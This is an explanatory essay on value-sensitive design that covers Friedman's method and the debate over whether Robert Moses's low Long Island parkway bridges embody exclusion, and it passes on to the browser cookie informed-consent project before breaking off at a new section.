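# Value-Sensitive Design: How Technologies Embody Competing Values, and the Evidence

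## What value-sensitive design claims and how it is carried out

Value-sensitive design is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology, alongside engineering concerns such as reliability and efficiency. Batya Friedman, an information systems researcher at the University of Washington, began it with colleagues in the 1990s, at first for computer systems. It rests on the claim that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, so a design is never purely technical.

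In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning illustrate the claim with a shared office calendar. If the calendar shows everyone's appointments in detail, colleagues can easily hold one another to account but find it hard to keep anything private. If the programmer changes one setting so that it shows only "busy" or "free", they can still find an hour for a meeting, but a manager can no longer tell a client visit from a dentist's appointment. The software works equally well with either setting, but the choice matters a good deal to the people in the office.

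Privacy and accountability are values, meaning things that a person or group considers important in life. Direct stakeholders are people or organisations that use a system or its output, such as the staff who open the calendar. Indirect stakeholders are all others whom the system affects, such as a job applicant whose name appears in an entry marked "interview". The applicant never opens the calendar but has good reason to care who reads it. A value tension arises when a design choice that serves one value makes another harder to realise, as with the level of detail in the calendar.

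### Where the method came from

By the early 1990s, personal computers and the Internet had spread computing from elite universities and large firms to homes, schools and ordinary offices. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, describe four research communities that were already studying how computing affected people. Philosophers working on computer ethics applied moral theory to questions such as privacy, and social scientists studied what happened when organisations installed new systems, but neither group gave engineers much guidance on what to build. Researchers on computer-supported cooperative work built systems, mainly tools for teams, and the largely Scandinavian school of participatory design involved workers in designing the systems they would use, but at the time both kept to the workplace. Friedman wanted an approach that would apply to any value and any kind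 of technology, and would start early enough to influence the result.

The first traces of value-sensitive design are in a 1992 paper by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer systems. They analysed what agency means for people and for machines, drew consequences for technical design, and called for empirical study of people's moral psychology, thus outlining the three parts of the later method. Friedman introduced the name in 1996 in a short article in the magazine *Interactions*. "Value-centered" and "value-based" design had also been candidates, but they seemed to imply that values would dominate every other technical consideration, and Friedman meant the method to work alongside existing engineering practice.

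In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the method. The account that includes the calendar followed in 2006. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) collected 14 techniques for applying the method, and the 2019 book has 17. By January 2018 a Google Scholar search for the method's name returned more than 3,500 works. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) set out an agenda for further work.

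### What counts as a value

The definition of a value has changed over time. In 1997 Friedman considered only human welfare and justice, and gave her preference for tea over soda as an example of the personal values she was leaving aside. The 2006 account broadened the term to whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples including children, clean air and morning tea. The current definition still covers whatever matters to people in their lives, but adds "a focus on ethics and morality". It appears in both the 2019 book and *About VSD*, a page on the method's website.

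This broad definition requires designers to pay most attention to moral matters but does not specify which moral theory to use. Friedman and Hendry deliberately left that choice open because they do not expect philosophers to settle their disagreements any time soon, and engineers have to build things in the meantime. A team can bring its own theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for instance, used the ethics of care when applying the method to robots in health care. Some moral philosophers find the definition too thin because it does not commit to a theory, while other critics think the method assumes too much agreement between cultures.

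Friedman and colleagues also insist that facts alone do not establish values. Even if a survey found that most staff are happy for managers to read their appointments, someone would still have to argue that the calendar ought to allow it. This is one reason the method involves more than asking people what they want and building it.

### The three investigations

Value-sensitive design combines a conceptual investigation of the values and stakeholders, an empirical investigation of the people, and a technical investigation that studies or builds the technology.

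The conceptual part starts with questions that a team can consider at a desk. Whom will the system affect, and how? Which values are at stake? Should a moral value such as privacy outweigh a non-moral one such as a pleasing appearance? The team lists the stakeholder groups and the likely benefits and harms for each, then works out which value each benefit or harm involves. Designers often neglect indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records software, which developers have often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy.

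"Stakeholder" refers to a role, not a type of person. A police officer on duty in a car with a video camera is a direct stakeholder in the recording system, but she becomes an indirect one when a colleague's car films her on an evening walk. The category of indirect stakeholders has no clear limit, because for some technologies it includes practically everybody. The 2006 account's rule of thumb is to give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Friedman and Hendry concede that they have no principled framework for deciding whom to include or how to weigh one group's interests against another's, which is a considerable gap in a method that promises to treat values in a principled way.

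The conceptual work also produces a working definition of each important value, usually a few sentences long. These definitions affect what designers look for, as the example of trust shows. Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier, proposed that we trust other people when they are in a position to hurt us but we expect them not to. The report *Trust in Cyberspace* had used the word for systems that perform as expected, including being correct, secure and reliable. An online shop whose servers never fail meets the report's definition, but if its owner quietly sells customers' addresses, it has betrayed their trust in the first sense, and measuring the servers would not reveal this.

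Empirical investigations address questions that analysis alone cannot answer. They can use any social science method, including interviews, surveys, experiments, records of behaviour and measurements of heart rate. Researchers typically ask how people rank competing values and whether their actions match what they say. They may also study the design organisation to see what its incentives reward. These investigations provide evidence of how particular people understand a value in a particular setting, and that understanding can be more precise than the word for the value suggests. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who dislikes a video system in the home. Asked why, the person might say that the family is allowed to know that someone is visiting, but not who it is. Asked why again, the person might explain that the visitor could be a new friend, which is not the family's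 business. The first answer is already useful to a designer, because a device that reported company without showing faces would address both the family's worry and the older person's objection.

A technical investigation studies the technology itself. It can examine which values the mechanisms of existing systems help or hinder. Some video links between offices, for example, transmit a blurred picture and others a sharp one. The sharp picture shows colleagues more about who is there and what they are doing, but gives the people on screen less privacy. A technical investigation can also involve building a new system. Ludwin Fuchs developed a notification service for groups of colleagues, and first had to decide how to rank two values. In the service, one person's wish for privacy overrides the others' wish to know what that person is doing.

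The method's developers put most weight on how its parts revise one another. Friedman and Hendry describe a project by Mok and Hyysalo on solar panels for the Dipoli, a heritage building by the architects Reima and Raili Pietilä on the campus of Aalto University in Finland. A conceptual investigation identified the values in play, among them cultural heritage, the prestige of the campus, ecological modernisation and cost. Architectural reviews and interviews with architects turned these into criteria, one of which was to produce renewable energy without greenwashing. The researchers then placed prototype panels on the roof. The panels' angle to the sun determined the expected energy yield, but it also changed the roof's silhouette, which was much of what made the building worth preserving. This led the researchers to a new concept, "subtle visibility", for an arrangement that would yield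 substantial energy and leave the roofscape largely intact. They did not have that idea when they drew up their list of values. A single project cannot rule out that a good architect who had never heard of the method would have reached the same compromise.

Designers may revise even their definition of a value. In work on browser cookies, Friedman and her colleagues began with a definition of informed consent and built software around it. Tests with users led them to add the criterion that a request for consent must not distract people too much from what they are doing.

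The parts of the method have no fixed order. Many projects start with the conceptual part, but others have started with interviews or a piece of technology. Friedman and Hendry reject as mistaken some critics' claim that the method requires teams to start with concepts.

When the investigations reveal a value tension, designers are advised to treat it as a constraint and look for a solution within it before concluding that one value must be sacrificed. Sometimes the solution lies partly outside the technology. The 2017 survey describes a system for sharing code and knowledge at a large software company, where employees were concerned about their privacy and reputation. The designers added features such as anonymous posting and also considered company policy, including whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. An office could treat its calendar the same way, by keeping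 the detailed entries but forbidding managers to use them in appraisals. Friedman and colleagues admit that supporting one value will sometimes directly hinder another. For those cases they recommend extensive discussion among the stakeholders, which is sensible, but the recommendation does not specify who decides if the discussion fails.

### Whose values, and which ones

Designers using the method are expected to distinguish three kinds of values. Explicitly supported values are those the designers commit to building into the system. They may come from a sponsor, grant terms or a public process, and the team can later judge the system against them. Designer values are the personal and professional values of the people doing the work. Stakeholder values are held by some of the people the system affects, but not necessarily by all of them or by the designers. In the calendar project, the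 company might have asked for accountability, the staff might care about privacy, and the programmer might strongly dislike workplace surveillance.

Friedman and colleagues remind designers that a system need not support every relevant value they hold. For example, a programmer who hides the details of appointments out of personal conviction, without telling anyone, has decided for the whole office. Under the method, designers may have such convictions but should be open about them, so that others can see where they differ from the project's aims.

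Friedman and colleagues list 13 values that system design often involves, with a working definition of each, to help teams notice values they might otherwise miss.

| Value | Working definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | The right to possess an object or information, to use and manage it, to earn income from it and to leave it to others |
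| Privacy | The claim or right of individuals to determine what others may learn about them |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups, whether it stems from existing social bias, from technical choices or from later use |
| Universal usability | Making everyone a successful user of information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
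| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways that one believes will serve one's goals |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who has received and understood the relevant information |
| Accountability | Properties that make it possible to trace actions to a particular person, group or institution |
| Courtesy | Treating people politely and with consideration |
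| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time, including what lasts and what changes |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Keeping ecosystems able to meet present needs without compromising future generations |

The first nine values come largely from two traditions in moral philosophy, one centred on duties and rights and the other on consequences. The authors added the other four because they thought them relevant to system design. An earlier 2003 version had 12 values and lacked courtesy. The authors call the list a heuristic, meaning a prompt for a team's thinking, and say that it is incomplete and that some entries overlap. They name compassion, humour, friendship and musicality among the many values it leaves out.

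Friedman and Hendry later warned that readers of any such list may treat its values as the ones that count and neglect people whose concerns are missing. They still kept the list. When the first version appeared, human values received little attention or money in system design, and designers could point to a printed list when they asked for resources. Teams could also build on earlier definitions. Critics have objected to the list and to its underlying belief that some values are universal.

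### The interactional position

Friedman and colleagues take what they call the interactional position, which holds that the features people design into a technology more readily support certain values and hinder others, while its actual use depends on the goals of the people interacting with it. They reject both the view that designers inscribe values into a technology and the view that social forces simply transmit values through it.

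Their example is a screwdriver. It is well suited to turning screws, and people can also use it as a poker, pry bar, cutting device or tool for digging up weeds. It works poorly as a ladle, pillow or wheel. Its shape therefore limits what people can easily do with it but still leaves them a wide choice.

This position is weaker than saying that a screwdriver or a calendar has values inscribed in it. A detailed calendar makes privacy difficult but not impossible, since staff who dislike it can write "appointment" in every box. The position is still incompatible with the neutrality thesis, which holds that only people and their uses of things carry values.

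The wording has varied somewhat. Friedman wrote in *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, the 1997 edited volume, that system designers "necessarily impart social and moral values" in their work, which sounds close to inscription. The 2019 book says that the features of a technology can embody values "at least to some extent". Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed 30 years of research in the wider field and found continuing debate about what a value is and whether values reside in people, in technology or in the interaction between them.

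The interactional position is plausible because it is moderate, but that also makes it rather hard to refute. If an office adopts the detailed calendar, supporters can attribute any decline in privacy to the calendar's features and the lack of a decline to the staff's goals. To learn from such a case, researchers have to hold either the features or the goals constant, for example by giving similar groups of people different versions of the calendar and comparing what they do.

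### Four claims that need different evidence

The case for value-sensitive design involves at least four separate claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that design features change what people do. Comparing the two calendars would test this, provided that teams were assigned a version at random or nearly so. A feature can change behaviour in ways its designer never thought about, so the claim doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

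Another claim is that designers can build an intended value into a technology. Testing this requires a record of the value the designers intended, made before the results are known, and then a check on whether the finished product supports that value in use. For example, a team might try to protect privacy by hiding appointment titles in a shared calendar, but colleagues might still guess them from the time and place. The feature would have changed what people see and do without protecting privacy.

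A separate claim is that the design changes what people think or how they fare. Records of use cannot establish this, because staff may mark half their entries as private and still feel as closely watched as before. Testing the claim requires measuring attitudes, health or well-being with a comparison group, preferably some time after the novelty has worn off.

The last claim is that the method yields better designs than ordinary practice. Researchers could test this by giving the same brief to comparable teams, only some of which use the method, and having the designs judged by people who do not know which teams used it. They would also need to define "better", since the method leaves the choice of moral theory open and so does not supply a definition.

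Friedman and Hendry say they chose to make their case through "proof-of-concept" projects, in which they would build a working system with the method and let sceptics challenge the system itself. Around 2000, they also decided not to specialise in one value, technology or group of people, so that unfamiliar settings would expose weaknesses in the approach. They report that the built systems were especially persuasive to people who had thought such design was impossible. These systems are the right kind of evidence that designers can build in a value they intend, at least where someone checked the result. They are much weaker evidence that the method beats ordinary practice, because a finished system does not show what the same team would have built without it.

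## The Long Island parkway bridges and whether an object can carry a value

Discussions of whether a design can favour a value often cite some road bridges over the parkways of Long Island, east of New York City. Parkways are landscaped roads for private cars. Robert Moses began building these in the 1920s to take people to his new state parks, above all Jones Beach, which opened in 1929. Moses held no elected office, but he directed much of New York's public building for decades.

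In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power they embody, as well as by their efficiency and environmental effects. His most striking example was a group of some two hundred unusually low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Most drivers would think nothing of their height, but according to Winner, Robert Moses specified it to discourage buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, therefore could not easily get to the beach, while families with cars could. If Winner is right, Moses built his prejudice into the bridges, and they continued to restrict access after he had lost power.

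Winner thought an artefact could be political without anyone intending it to be. In the most important cases, he wrote, the question of intent hardly arises, because earlier choices have already biased a technology towards some people's interests. But the bridges are his main case for the bolder claim that a person can deliberately build a social result into a structure, so it matters whether the story is true.

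### Intention, effect and exclusion

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro had it from two interviews. The sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined them in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999). One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer under Moses, whom Moses had reportedly instructed to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a Long Island regional planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving and measured one with a yardstick. The clearance at the kerb was eleven feet, not the fourteen he expected, and he immediately concluded that Moses had wanted to keep buses out. Koppelman inferred this motive from the height, so Shapiro is the only witness to an instruction. He was speaking decades after the event, and Joerges knew of no earlier source.

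Joerges also offered an innocent explanation for the low bridges. Park authorities throughout the United States barred buses and lorries from parkways, a rule that went back to the carriage drives of the nineteenth century. He knew of one exception from those days, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which buses could use only after a long dispute. American engineers he corresponded with did not find the low bridges puzzling, since buses were not allowed on the parkways and higher bridges would have cost a good deal more.

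The ban makes the innocent explanation possible, but it doesn't rule out that the bridges were built low to keep buses out. A later legislature can repeal a ban, and Shapiro told Caro that Moses understood this. "You can't change a bridge after it's up," he said. Ein Habar (2023) quotes the passage from Caro's book in *Path Dependence*, a legal study of American urban highways. Someone who wanted buses off the parkways for good would have had a reason to build low even with the ban in force. Ein Habar writes as though the ban came after the bridges, but if Joerges has the history right, it was older than Moses's roads.

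Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, doubted the story until he compared the bridges in 2017. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, he compared the clearances of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 structures on other parkways of the period. The other parkways included the Saw Mill and the Hutchinson River, from the Westchester County system that Moses was trying to imitate. The Southern State clearances were usually a foot or more lower, according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

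His measurements are the best evidence anyone has added since Caro. Joerges had written that Moses did nothing on Long Island that other parks commissioners did not do, which now looks wrong about the height of the bridges. If the ban on buses covered all parkways, as Joerges says, it cannot explain why one of them has lower bridges than the rest, but cost might. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, told the Post that Caro was wrong and that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs, had attributed the height to cost. In the opinion piece *Buttigieg’s ‘Systemic Racism’ Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, the historian Vincent Cannato accepts the measurements but denies that they prove prejudice. He is right, because a planner might build low either to save money or to keep out buses. The one-foot difference would also be stronger evidence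 of intention if we knew that a 1920s bus could have passed under the Westchester bridges, since otherwise building lower would have done little more to keep buses out.

So two men who worked on the bridges gave different reasons for their height. Hardly anyone disputes that Moses was prejudiced. Joerges calls him a "structural racist", though one who never pursued an explicitly racist scheme, and Cannato and Campanella are at least as critical of his views. His prejudice makes Shapiro's testimony easier to believe, though it may also have led readers to accept a good story on thin evidence. Both camps tend to overlook the possibility that Moses wanted to keep buses out of the landscape without wanting to exclude their passengers. He thought of the parkways as long, narrow parks and took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings.

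The bridges' physical effect is much easier to establish than Moses's intent. A full-size coach does not fit under the low overpasses. In April 2018, a bus bringing students back from spring break hit one on the Southern State Parkway. Six passengers were seriously injured and 37 others had lesser injuries, as Ein Habar recounts.

It is less clear whether the bridges kept people from the beach. Caro wrote that buses had to take local roads instead, which made the trip discouragingly long. But a railway had run out to Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Cannato reports that in the summer of 1937 the North Shore Bus Company published a timetable with several daily routes from Flushing, Queens, to Jones Beach. Moses had, however, vetoed a branch of the railway to Jones Beach itself. In a 1951 report to the mayor, which Joerges quotes, Moses blamed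 an 80-cent one-way fare for sending low-income families to Coney Island instead, which was already overcrowded.

Jones Beach did stay largely white. According to Joerges, it was still largely white in the 1990s, when many more Black families had cars, though he relied on his correspondents' impressions. If they were right, low bridges cannot be the main reason it stayed that way. Cannato adds that in 1930 fewer than one in twenty of the city's residents were Black and very few were Latino, so a barrier to buses would have stopped mostly white workers in the early years. That fits fairly well with Caro, who wrote of "poor and lower-middle-class families", but less well with retellings that mention only race.

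Officials may also have kept some visitors out. Mobilities Journal's *Robert Moses' Southern State Parkway*, a student project and a weak source, repeats a claim that buses needed permits to enter the state parks and that groups of Black visitors found them very hard to get. If so, the permit system may have mattered more than the bridges. Separating the two effects would require counts of visitors by race, income and means of travel, which neither side has produced. The bridges probably made the journey slower for people without cars, but nobody has shown how many stayed at home because of it.

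### What happened to the story

By 1998 a citation index of journals listed 151 citations of Winner's essay, which Joerges thought was a serious undercount because the index left out books. He compared the retellings to the game of Chinese whispers. One German article included several claims that are not in Winner's essay: that Moses was an architect, that the parkways were motorways and the only way to the beach, and that Winner had discovered the low bridges himself.

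The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal. They did not defend Winner, but they thought it equally mistaken to declare the story refuted, since that would imply that someone had established what Moses intended. They considered the story an urban legend that keeps changing and never reaches a conclusion. In *Scams cannot be busted*, Joerges (1999) objected that urban legends have no known author and almost never have any documents behind them. He said that Moses's intentions had never been his point. He wanted teachers to handle such parables with care, and he doubted Winner's claim about artefacts in general. He also admitted that he had deliberately picked revisionist histories of Moses to argue against the idea that planners can control social life by building things. His history therefore argues for one side, and readers should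 weigh it as they would Caro's.

Joerges expected the story to be cited less in future, but in 2021 Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, told it at a press conference, and newspapers and historians debated it again. Woolgar and Cooper were right to be wary of claims about what Moses was thinking. Their scepticism should not extend to the whole dispute, though, because anyone can measure the bridges, and Campanella's measurements changed the argument.

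### Where in the bridge is the value?

Even if the history of the bridges were complete, philosophers would disagree about whether they carry a value. Many people outside philosophy take the neutrality thesis for granted, but few philosophers defend it at length. The philosopher Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. Bridges can't endorse anything, so it is hard to argue under this definition that they carry values.

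Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* sets out Pitt's argument that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. For the claim that an artefact contains a value to mean much, Pitt argues, we must be able to identify the value by observing the artefact, and we cannot. He asks his opponents to point to the value in a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses. They might point to the figure for the clearance, but that is a distance, like the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no reason to call one a human value and the other just a number. He finds the finished bridge no more helpful, because we can observe and weigh its bricks and stone but cannot find racism among them.

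The argument is strongest in a hypothetical case of two parkways with identical bridges. One planner chose the height to save money, and the other chose it to keep poor people off the beach. Because the bridges are identical, the difference may seem to lie only in the planners.

Pitt also argues that people attach different values to the same object. A university's president may see its football stadium as a symbol of prestige while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career, and it is unclear whose value the stadium would contain. A design may also fail to promote the value it supposedly contains. If manufacturers had responded to the low bridges by making lower buses, Black families could have reached the beach. As for the trivial sense, Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety, but he sees nothing special about technology in this because everyone who makes decisions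 does the same. He also suspects that people who blame machines want to avoid responsibility for their own actions.

Miller answers that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. The bridges would have been effective partly because hardly anyone noticed. He also argues that values can be detected. Designers sometimes state them in design documents, and when they don't, an investigator can ask what reason there could be for a feature, much as physicists inferred the electron from the behaviour of water drops near charged plates. Miller answers the question of whose value it is by pointing to a banknote, which is money even if some people do not believe it is, because enough people do. The banknote example also applies to the two identical bridges, though Miller does not use it that way. A perfect forgery would match a real note in every measurement but would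 not be legal tender. Some facts about an object depend on its history, and the value it carries might be one of them.

This kind of inference needs evidence, however, and the evidence about the bridges is inconclusive where the witnesses disagree. Miller avoids this problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that Winner's history is correct.

He then argues that embodied values are important because objects last. Most Americans have moved away from the racial attitudes of the 1920s, but Moses's overpasses are still there. Rebuilding can be so expensive that later generations are practically stuck with a decision, as with the New York subway, whose designers did not provide for people who cannot climb stairs. I do not think this refutes Pitt, who could agree that the effects last for a century and still maintain that the value was Moses's and the bridge is only an obstruction.

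Joerges, a critic of Winner, argues that buildings get their power from the rights people attach to them, which determine who owns a space, who may enter it and who decides. This is a useful correction in the case of the beach, where bans and fares probably mattered as much as the bridges themselves. But he goes too far when he adds that physical form constrains people only rarely and in trivial ways, since a permit would not have kept the bus from hitting the overpass in 2018.

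### Accounts on which objects can embody values

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes accept that technologies can embody values, but only under certain conditions. An artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and, because they did, using it is conducive to the value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design dikes to prevent flooding and the dikes do so under suitable conditions. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. The value also has to depend on the object's physical properties. A rare stamp may be valuable, but it does not embody value by being rare, because rarity is not a physical property.

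These conditions distinguish the embodied value from the intended value, which is what the designers aim for, and the realised value, which is what comes about in use. The embodied value can differ from both, because designers may aim for safety but build a bad dike, or build a good one that somebody later neglects. Van de Poel and Kroes use "disvalue" when the thing in question is bad, so strictly they would ask whether the bridges embody a disvalue.

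Michael Klenk thinks that tying embodied values to designers' intentions causes two problems. It makes the values hard to know, because we may be unable to find out what the designers intended, and it implies that the values can't change. His own account relies on affordances, a term from psychology for the actions that an object makes possible or more likely for someone in given circumstances. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a newborn baby. Klenk holds that artefacts embody values because they have affordances that we have reason to value. Those affordances depend on the object and also on its users and surroundings, so an artefact can gain or lose a value without being altered.

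The dispute over Moses illustrates the first problem. If the embodied value depends on what he intended, we have to decide between Shapiro and Vollmer before we can say anything about the bridges. Klenk can start instead with what a family without a car was able to do. But every bridge stops some vehicle. Joerges infers from a joking reference to Winner by Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, that Moses's bridges also discriminate against luxury coaches. Anyone who uses affordances therefore has to say which of an object's many obstacles matter morally, and that requires a theory of justice or something like it.

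Philip Brey, another philosopher of technology, defines embedded values by an artefact's consequences, whatever its manufacturer intended. In his account, an artefact has a built-in consequence when that consequence recurs across its central uses, and it embeds a value when the consequence promotes or harms that value. A petrol car, for example, pollutes the air wherever its owner drives it, though not when it is displayed in a museum.

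Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He means this only as a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails it may still embody a value. His gravest example comes from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, where the furnaces had extra chambers for speed and mixed the ashes of different people, a combination no ordinary crematorium would have a use for.

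The accounts give these verdicts on whether the bridges embody exclusion:

| Position | If Moses intended the exclusion | If he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No. The value was his, and the bridges are only bridges | No |
| Van de Poel and Kroes | Yes, provided that the low clearance tends to keep people out | No, however many people it keeps out |
| Klenk | Yes, so far as the bridges make the beach harder to reach for people without cars | The same |
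| Brey | Yes, if ordinary use of the parkways regularly leaves those people worse off | The same |
| Miller's principle | Yes, but only if cost, scenery and the ban on buses do not justify the height | The principle does not apply, which leaves the question open |

In the table, only Van de Poel and Kroes change their answer from a plain yes to a plain no. They would also have to look closely at what Moses intended. If he wanted to keep buses out for the sake of the scenery, the bridges may embody a value such as the beauty of the landscape, and the exclusion of poor families would be a side effect. The 1937 bus timetable does not by itself rule out a yes, because Van de Poel and Kroes require only that the design can contribute to the result under appropriate circumstances. The timetable is more of a problem for Brey, who requires the consequence to occur regularly.

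Miller might not welcome one result of his principle. Suppose that Shapiro was telling the truth, but that low bridges also saved a lot of money. The savings would be another reasonable justification for the height, so the principle could not establish that the bridges embody racism, even though Moses was thinking of nothing else. Miller could still reach that conclusion, because his account also allows that unintended results can reveal a value judgement that designers never put into words. For example, colour film once reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly, which he takes to show whose photographs its makers had in mind. If Moses never thought about bus passengers, one could say something similar about his parkways.

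### Facts, and the word "embody"

Friedman's interactional position is that a technology's features favour some values, while people's goals shape how it is actually used. This applies to the bridges whatever Moses intended. The low clearance hinders access by bus, and the outcome depends on how people and bus companies respond. The North Shore company, for example, took other roads. Friedman and her colleagues can hold this position without claiming that the bridges themselves contain values.

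Mary Flanagan and Helen Nissenbaum, who developed a related method for games, write more strongly that technologies embody values whether or not their designers mean them to. By that wording, bridges that obstruct people without cars embody a value even if Moses only wanted to save money. It is hard to think of an observation about the parkways that would favor one wording over the other. Flanagan and Nissenbaum accept that use and context matter, and Friedman's later wording comes close to theirs. But readers may take the stronger wording, "embodies exclusion", to mean that people were in fact excluded, and nobody has measured whether the bridges kept people from Jones Beach.

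Several of the disagreements in this case are about facts. A dated letter might settle whether Moses gave Shapiro the instruction. Engineers could estimate what an extra foot of clearance would have cost in the 1920s, and historians could look for records of who came to the beach and how. Van de Poel and Kroes might agree with Klenk on all of these facts and still disagree about whether a cheap, low, well-meant bridge embodies exclusion, because they differ over what "embodies" means. Pitt and Miller similarly differ over what "value" means. Pitt defines a value as something that moves a person to act, whereas Miller counts anything that serves as a basis for ranking one state of affairs above another. Miller's definition at least leaves open whether an object could embody a value, while Pitt's comes close to settling the question in advance.

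The choice of word still has practical consequences. Miller worries that engineers who think of their products as neutral will leave the moral questions to users, and he cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted to exploiting this attitude among technicians. An account that requires intention is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it is a poor guide for an engineer who is deciding whether to raise an overpass and needs to know which people cannot get under it.

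Van de Poel and Kroes's conditions are easier to apply when a project's designers recorded the value they intended, because nobody has to reconstruct it from an interview decades later.

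## Browser cookies and informed consent

Friedman's project on browser cookies has the kind of written record that the parkway bridges lack. Around 2000, she worked with Edward Felten, Lynette Millett and Daniel Howe to define informed consent, the value they wanted to support, before they redesigned anything.

### What a cookie does

When a browser requests a web page, the server normally cannot tell whether the same browser requested another page a second earlier. This makes an online shopping basket hard to build, because the server cannot connect the second item with the first. A cookie solves this problem with a short piece of text that the server sends along with a page. The browser stores the text and returns it with later requests to the same server, which can then recognise the browser.

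Companies can use the same mechanism for tracking. A newspaper's page may include an advertisement that the browser fetches from an advertising company's server, and that server can set its own cookie, called a third-party cookie. If the company also advertises on a recipe site and a pharmacy's site, the browser sends it the same cookie from all three sites, and the company can compile a list of the pages someone has read. The reader chose to visit the newspaper but may never have heard of the advertising company.

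Engineers had recognized the problem by February 1997, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes Internet standards, published a cookie standard that required browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default. Advertising networks protested that this threatened their business, and browsers continued to accept the cookies.

### Five criteria and an audit

Friedman and colleagues cite two figures from 2000 to show the gap between what websites did and what users wanted. The US Federal Trade Commission found that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users about it nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

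The team defined informed consent by five criteria. They drew on the ethics of research with human subjects, including the Belmont Report, a US statement of principles for protecting study participants.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a request about cookies could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Accurate information about the benefits and harms that one might reasonably expect | The browser shows the cookie's name and expiry date but not what the company will do with it |
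| Comprehension | The person interprets the information accurately | The user takes "third party" to mean the shop's delivery firm |
| Voluntariness | Nobody controls or coerces the decision | A clinic's booking page turns away anyone who declines advertising cookies |
| Competence | The person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities needed to consent | A seven-year-old clicks "OK" |
| Agreement | A reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw at any time | The only button says "OK" |

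A designer cannot make up for failing one criterion by doing better on another, since even a clear explanation is little use to someone who cannot decline. Competence is probably the hardest criterion for software to support, because a browser cannot identify who is at the keyboard.

Millett, Friedman and Felten, in *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), applied the criteria to successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over five years, starting in 1995. They found that cookies had become more visible, and that users had more options for accepting or declining them and could see what a cookie contained. But they also identified six remaining problems, some of them "startling".

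Both browsers gave users some information about cookies, but not about the likely harms and benefits, which a person needs to know to decide whether to accept them. In Internet Explorer, a user who objected to third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time. Neither browser alerted users before a site used a cookie it had already stored, or told them the purpose. A site may store a cookie once and read it hundreds of times, and the reading is what makes tracking possible. As in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie by default without telling the user.

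### The redesigned browser

The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source code behind Netscape Navigator, to add a sidebar beside the web page. Each time a site set a cookie, a new entry appeared there, red for a third-party cookie and green for any other. Friedman and colleagues call this peripheral awareness. Someone reading an article could notice a dozen new red entries and carry on reading. The other two mechanisms let users call up information about a particular cookie, or about cookies in general, when they needed it, and click on an entry to manage that cookie.

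User tests during this work led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. A browser that strictly followed the original five might stop and ask the user about every cookie. In a 2003 draft, Friedman, Kahn and Borning use this setting as an example of a design that supports informed consent but is such a nuisance that it is largely unusable.

The nuisance also threatens consent. People who have answered many trivial requests may be numb to them by the time one with serious consequences appears. If the requests become intolerable, people accept or decline by rote, and clicking "accept" still looks like agreement even though they have not considered the question.

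The sidebar avoids this problem by not prompting users for a decision. But the entry for a cookie appears when the site sets it, so users who object have to act afterwards, and users who never look at the sidebar have not agreed to anything. The team accepted less opportunity to decline in order to reduce distraction. That seems reasonable for a cookie that keeps track of a shopping basket, but it is harder to defend for one that tracks a person across dozens of sites.

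### From value to design requirement

Critics have complained that value-sensitive design lacks a concrete procedure for turning values into requirements engineers can implement. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (Maocheia-Ricci and Law, 2026) describes Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy as a response.

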